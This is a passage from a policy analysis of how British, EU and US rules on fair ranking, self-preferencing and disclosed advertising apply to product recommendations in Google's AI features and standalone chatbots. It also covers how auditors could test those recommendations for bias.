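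The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank organic results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, advertises on Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI features or has exercised legal rights against the company. If the maker of laptop B buys Google ads and the maker of laptop A doesn't, Google can't rank B's page higher for that reason. It also can't demote a laptop reviewer for refusing to let AI Overviews use its tests.

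Google must also apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from others, except for up to six months while it tests a new feature. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* use Google's box of flight options as an example. Google may fill the box entirely with its own data, but it must position the box on the page by the same criteria it uses for everything else.

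Google must give publishers 30 business days' notice of a change, about six weeks, if they can act to protect their ranking, and 15 if the change is significant and explainable but there is nothing specific they can do. It doesn't have to reveal information that would help people manipulate results, or the proxy signals behind its ranking scores. This is sensible because sellers tune their pages to any rule they know. But the CMA also wants the notices to help publishers spot discrimination, and any discrimination is likely to involve the proxy signals that Google can withhold.

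Publishers can complain that a change has distorted a market, and Google must report the complaints to the CMA if at least 50 publishers object within 30 business days. If a change pushes 40 workshops that sell refurbished laptops far down the rankings, complaints from all 40 wouldn't be enough to trigger a report. A single media group with 50 separately branded sites could trigger one alone. The CMA can still take up the workshops' case on its own initiative. However, the process excludes complaints that are solely about one publisher's rank relative to another's, which is the complaint the maker of B is most likely to have.

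### What "objective" leaves open

When the CMA consulted on the rule, a few respondents asked it to define "objective" and tie the term to standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA declined because it considered the plain meaning clear enough (*Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Its notes give relevance, quality and user context as examples of criteria.

That leaves Google free to decide how much each criterion counts. A weighting that favours A's screen and one that favours B's battery could both pass as objective, and Google could apply either one equally to every laptop. The requirement therefore enforces neutrality of treatment. It also enforces some neutrality of aim, because it rules out the most likely commercial motives for favouring someone. It doesn't require neutrality of effect, so A can have all the first places because of a single point.

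It is also unclear whether the rule covers the order of the laptops. If AI Mode recommends B above A and cites three reviews, the reviews are organic search results, and Google has to choose and present them fairly. But the sentence that puts B first is Google's own text about two products. The CMA's wording covers organic results "within content generated" by the AI features, which could mean the cited pages and not the products. In that case, the rule would not cover the order of the products, which is the order that matters most to buyers.

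Another difficulty is that the requirement applies to Google's decisions, and an order that results from input-order bias may not count as a decision, at least until Google's engineers know about the bias.

The requirement doesn't apply to paid results, or to how much of the page Google gives them. Several respondents wanted it to, and some pointed out that ads and organic results are becoming harder to tell apart. The requirement wouldn't cover Google's tests of ads inside AI recommendations, so the maker of E could buy a labelled place above A. The label may not help much, since "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken persuasion in the books experiment.

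### The EU's ban on favouring your own services

The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google broke this rule by giving its shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than its rivals'. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this breach.

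The Commission's idea of ranking is broader than the CMA's. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains that ranking includes how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it gets pictures, and what users can do with it on the page. By that standard, an assistant that listed A and B side by side but gave only A a photograph and a "buy" button would be ranking A higher. The decision also covers Google's paid shopping unit, whereas the British rule excludes paid results. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm.

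The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day of delay. Ten days at the maximum rate would cost more than the original fine.

Google changed its European results in September. According to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* (2026), searches for travel and restaurants now show one specialised search engine, such as Expedia, at the top, then two others with fewer details, and then a row of individual businesses without live prices. The remedy reduces Google's advantage over Expedia, but one specialised engine still has to come first, and Google's algorithm determines the ranking.

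Google says the changes make search worse, and that earlier changes cut free direct bookings for European businesses by 30%. Every figure behind the warning comes from Google, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*. In mid-October the Commission was still assessing whether the changes were enough, according to Smartmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*.

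The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how its principles apply to them. When a writer for Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) asked AI Mode for flight information, it linked only to Google Flights. This was one person's informal test, apparently outside the EU, so at most it suggests what a proper test should look for.

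Even if the ban on self-preferencing were fully extended to AI Mode, it would not help the makers of laptops A and B. The ban protects Google's competitors, such as other comparison sites. If Google sells neither laptop, it can put either one first without favouring itself.

### Duties to disclose

Other European rules concern disclosure. A 2019 EU regulation requires search engines to publish the main parameters behind their rankings and the relative importance of each, including any way to pay for a higher position. They don't have to publish their algorithms or anything that would enable manipulation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. OpenAI's help page on shopping results lists the main inputs, as such a description would, but gives little idea of how much each one counts.

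EU consumer law also bans search results that include paid placements without clearly disclosing them. If the maker of B secretly paid for first place in an assistant's answer, this ban would apply as long as the answer counts as a search result.

US law imposes no general duty to rank fairly, and courts might strike one down. In 2014 a federal judge held that the First Amendment protected the Chinese search engine Baidu's choice of what to show. Courts could treat an AI-written answer differently, but a company would certainly make the same First Amendment argument.

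Undisclosed advertising, however, can violate the general ban on deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. FTC staff told search engine companies in 2002, and again in 2013, that failing to distinguish paid results from organic ones could be deceptive. In 2023, staff wrote that people should know if a chatbot is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. Staff guidance isn't binding, but the ban itself applies to chatbots too.

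The FTC also has a binding rule for sellers, in force since October 2024, that bans fake reviews and prohibits businesses from passing off review sites they control as independent. A laptop maker that publishes a "Best laptops" article without its logo could therefore break US law even if every sentence is true. A company whose assistant repeats the article probably would not, since no one paid it and it may not know who wrote the page.

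### Do the rules reach standalone chatbots?

The British requirement applies only to Google and does not cover its Gemini assistant. Press Gazette's *Google search AI Overviews AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* reports that the CMA left Gemini out of its 2025 designation because very few people used it the way they use general search. Two newspaper groups had argued for including it, and the CMA says it will keep the question under review. For now, the rule gives some protection to a British shopper who asks AI Mode about laptops, but none to one who asks Gemini or ChatGPT.

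The EU went further under a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

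Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) lists OpenAI's main duties. The company must assess and reduce systemic risks, have an outside auditor check its compliance every year, give approved researchers access to data, and keep a public archive of its ads. None of these duties requires OpenAI to rank products fairly. The systemic risks on the Commission's list include illegal content, harm to minors, and threats to elections and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights in EU law extend to consumer protection, so a regulator could treat biased recommendations as a systemic risk, though that would be a new use of the law.

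Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the new duties under the designation as applying to ChatGPT's search function. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which doesn't settle whether the duties cover a laptop list written without a search.

| Rule | What it asks of an order | AI Mode | ChatGPT |
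|---|---|---|---|
| UK fair ranking requirement | Same objective criteria for all, no credit for ads or deals | Yes | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act | No favouring the platform's own services | Under discussion | Not so far |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nothing directly, but risk assessments, audits and an ad archive | Probably, as part of Google Search | From January 2027 |
| US ban on deceptive practices | No disguised advertising | Yes | Yes |

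The Digital Markets Act currently seems to treat chatbots more as challengers to Google than as platforms that need restraining. In July the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has appealed, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

### What the companies promise

Where the law sets no rules, users depend on what companies say about themselves. OpenAI, for example, promises that ads don't influence answers. A Google spokesperson responded to the British rule by calling its ranking systems fair and transparent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

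| Promise | What a user can check | What a user can't check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ads are separate and don't influence answers | Whether labelled ads stay out of the answer | Whether advertisers do better in the organic list |
| Google: rankings are fair and show the best results | Which results come first | How Google weighs its criteria |
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude | Whether ads appear | Whether any other commercial interest affects the answer |

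For the last column, nobody outside the companies appears to have published a direct test. The one relevant official finding is the Commission's conclusion that Google favoured its own services. Anthropic's promise is the easiest to monitor because any visible ad would break it. The promise also removes one motive for biasing the list, but buyers still can't learn from it why Claude puts A above B.

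Google's policy on site reputation abuse penalises established websites that publish other companies' content to exploit the site's good ranking. An agency's praise for laptop B on a newspaper's website might violate this policy. But newspapers also earn money from honest shopping guides written with partners, and the Commission is investigating whether Google treats news publishers unfairly in search. In the UK, Google has offered to assess whether the policy has unintended effects on markets. A company that filters out manipulation may therefore have to defend its filter to the authorities that want its rankings to be fair.

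### What would an auditor need?

The CMA originally proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes. Seven respondents supported it, but Google called it unnecessary and offered to audit itself under the CMA's oversight. The final requirement does not include an independent audit. Google must instead give the CMA a plan, describe its internal policies and how it enforces them, and report on its compliance every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. The CMA can still demand data or commission an expert report if it becomes suspicious. Relying on suspicion seems weak, because the kind of favouritism at issue would rarely look suspicious from outside.

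An outside tester could prove little by comparing how advertisers and non-advertisers rank. Big brands buy more ads and also have more reviews, so they might rank higher even under a rule that ignores advertising. A better test would be to choose at random which of a group of similar sellers start advertising, and then see whether their organic rankings improve.

The test would need many answers because the lists vary so much. Suppose B comes first in 40% of lists when its maker doesn't advertise. A tester would need about 1,500 independent answers with advertising and 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 41% would take about 38,000 of each. A company could therefore favour its advertisers slightly with little risk that outsiders would detect it.

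An auditor with inside access could get much better evidence from far fewer answers. They could freeze one version of the system, give it a stored question with the same retrieved documents, and change only the record of whether B's maker advertises. If the model's randomness were also fixed, any change in the order must come from that record. The auditor could test the platform's treatment of its own products the same way, by relabelling Google Flights as another company's service and checking whether it keeps its place. These tests require the logs of what the engine retrieved, the instructions the model received and any product data from commercial partners, none of which a user can see.

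Even that test could miss an indirect influence. Suppose the system never sees who advertises but favours brands that many people search for. If advertising leads more people to search for B, B rises in the ranking. Google could truthfully say that it doesn't consider whether B's maker advertises, even though the advertising helped B. An auditor would have to trace what influences each signal, and the regulator would have to decide whether popularity gained through advertising is an objective criterion.

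The answer depends on the meaning of the word the CMA declined to define. An auditor can establish that Google gives the screen the same weight for every laptop, but not that the weight is right. For a close pair such as A and B, the auditor would need Google to state its weights in advance so that the list could be checked against them.

ChatGPT's yearly audits in the EU won't automatically check OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, because they test compliance with the Digital Services Act, which doesn't contain that requirement. Researchers could use the public ad archive to see who advertised and when, and compare the dates with changes in ChatGPT's organic lists. They would still need OpenAI's logs to tell whether an ad or a good new review caused a change.
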